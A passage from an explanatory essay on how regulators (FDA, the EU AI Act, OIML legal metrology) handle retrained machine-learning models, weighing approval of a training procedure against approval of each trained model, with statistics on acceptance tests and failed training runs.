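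The value of a plan like this depends on its acceptance test. Suppose a retrained model passes if it is no more than 0.2 percentage points worse than the one before it. After ten updates, the device could be 2 percentage points worse than the version the FDA reviewed, even though every update passed. A manufacturer can prevent this by comparing each new model with the original.

#### The EU AI Act

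Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system creates new compliance duties, and a customer who makes one may become legally responsible as the system's provider. According to CERRE, a change is likely to count as substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose.

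Its example is software that ranks job applicants for a shop. Using it to decide promotions as well, with staff attendance data and video analysis, would probably count. Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is less clear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Lowering the score needed for the shortlist is also borderline, even though no weights change. Experience with the ship detector supports treating a new threshold as a real change.

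Much depends on what the provider declares at the start. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment can cover more later updates. In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

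#### Measuring instruments

Legal metrology is the regulation of measuring instruments such as electricity meters, whose readings are used to calculate people's bills. *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from OIML, the field's international organisation, treats the weights of a deep learning model as "type-specific parameters" relevant to conformity assessment. If the weights belong to the approved type, a meter with retrained weights is no longer the same type, even if its architecture is unchanged.

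This is the clearest statement in any of these fields that approval concerns the trained model. It is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare a checksum of the weights in a meter with the approved version's checksum. A match shows only that the weights are the same, and OIML warns that knowing the weights does not let anyone assess how the model performs in complex situations. OIML also has a category for software with device-specific parameters that may change during use, and such software may include machine learning. A meter that adapts to one household might belong in this category.

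### Approving a procedure or approving each model

The main argument for approving a procedure is that slow approval itself harms safety. If a retrained detector would miss half as many pedestrians at night, every month of review keeps the worse one on the road. A manufacturer that expects a full review for each update may also delay improvements so it can submit them together, or skip small ones. And some products, such as the sepsis model, need different weights at each hospital, so a regulator could never review them all.

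However, the product contains one model, and a procedure that usually works can still produce run B. If a company trains 20 networks and all of them turn out well, the share of bad networks could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong would be infeasible for large networks, because it would take about 3,000 training runs, each followed by tests thorough enough to recognise a bad network.

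A procedure that includes a test of every new model is much easier to defend. The regulator reviews the test once, and the manufacturer applies it to each candidate. The FDA's plans come close to this. For the pedestrian detector, the test should have a separate limit for night, since run B would pass a limit on the overall miss rate. The manufacturer should also have to report every candidate that fails. If a bad network has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that trains a bad design 12 times has a 46% chance of at least one pass.

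How much to rely on the procedure also depends on the danger. For software that only gives advice, a good release test may be enough for routine updates. For emergency braking, where a bad update could reach every car within days, an independent assessor should see the test results for each trained model before release.

Developers who build on someone else's general-purpose model can't offer its training procedure for approval, because the supplier controls it and can change it without asking them. They can instead test each version the supplier releases, and keep the old one in the product until the new one passes.
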